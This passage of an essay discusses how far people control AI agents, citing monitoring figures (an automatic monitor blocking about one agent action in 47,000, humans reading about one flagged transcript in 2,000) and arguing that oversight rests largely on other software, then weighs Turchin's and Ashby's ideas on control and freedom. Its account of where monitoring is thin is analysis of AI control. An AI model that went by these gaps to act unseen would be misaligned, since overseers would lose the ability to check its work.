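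Whether people are really at the level of control above the agents therefore depends on what they can see. In August, an automatic monitor at Anthropic blocked about one agent action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People read about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. Sampling can work well if the automatic systems pick the right cases. But most of the control over the agents then comes from other software, and people will notice its mistakes only if it flags them.

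Agents are multiplying faster than the people who supervise them, as Turchin's law of branching growth would predict, and this makes them harder to control. By Ashby's law of requisite variety, a few supervisors can cope only if something reduces the variety that reaches them, and at present additional machines do this.

The question of creativity matters most for Turchin's defence of freedom. He predicted that a society without creative freedom would decay, which gave even a selfish ruler a reason to leave people free. But this prediction assumes that only people can produce novelty. If machines could produce it too, a society could suppress its citizens and still develop. Defenders can answer that, according to METR's findings, the assumption still held in November 2026 for the most important research. They can add that Turchin never thought people could deduce their highest goals from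 evolution. People who want to remain free would then have to defend freedom as something they have chosen, even if progress no longer required it.
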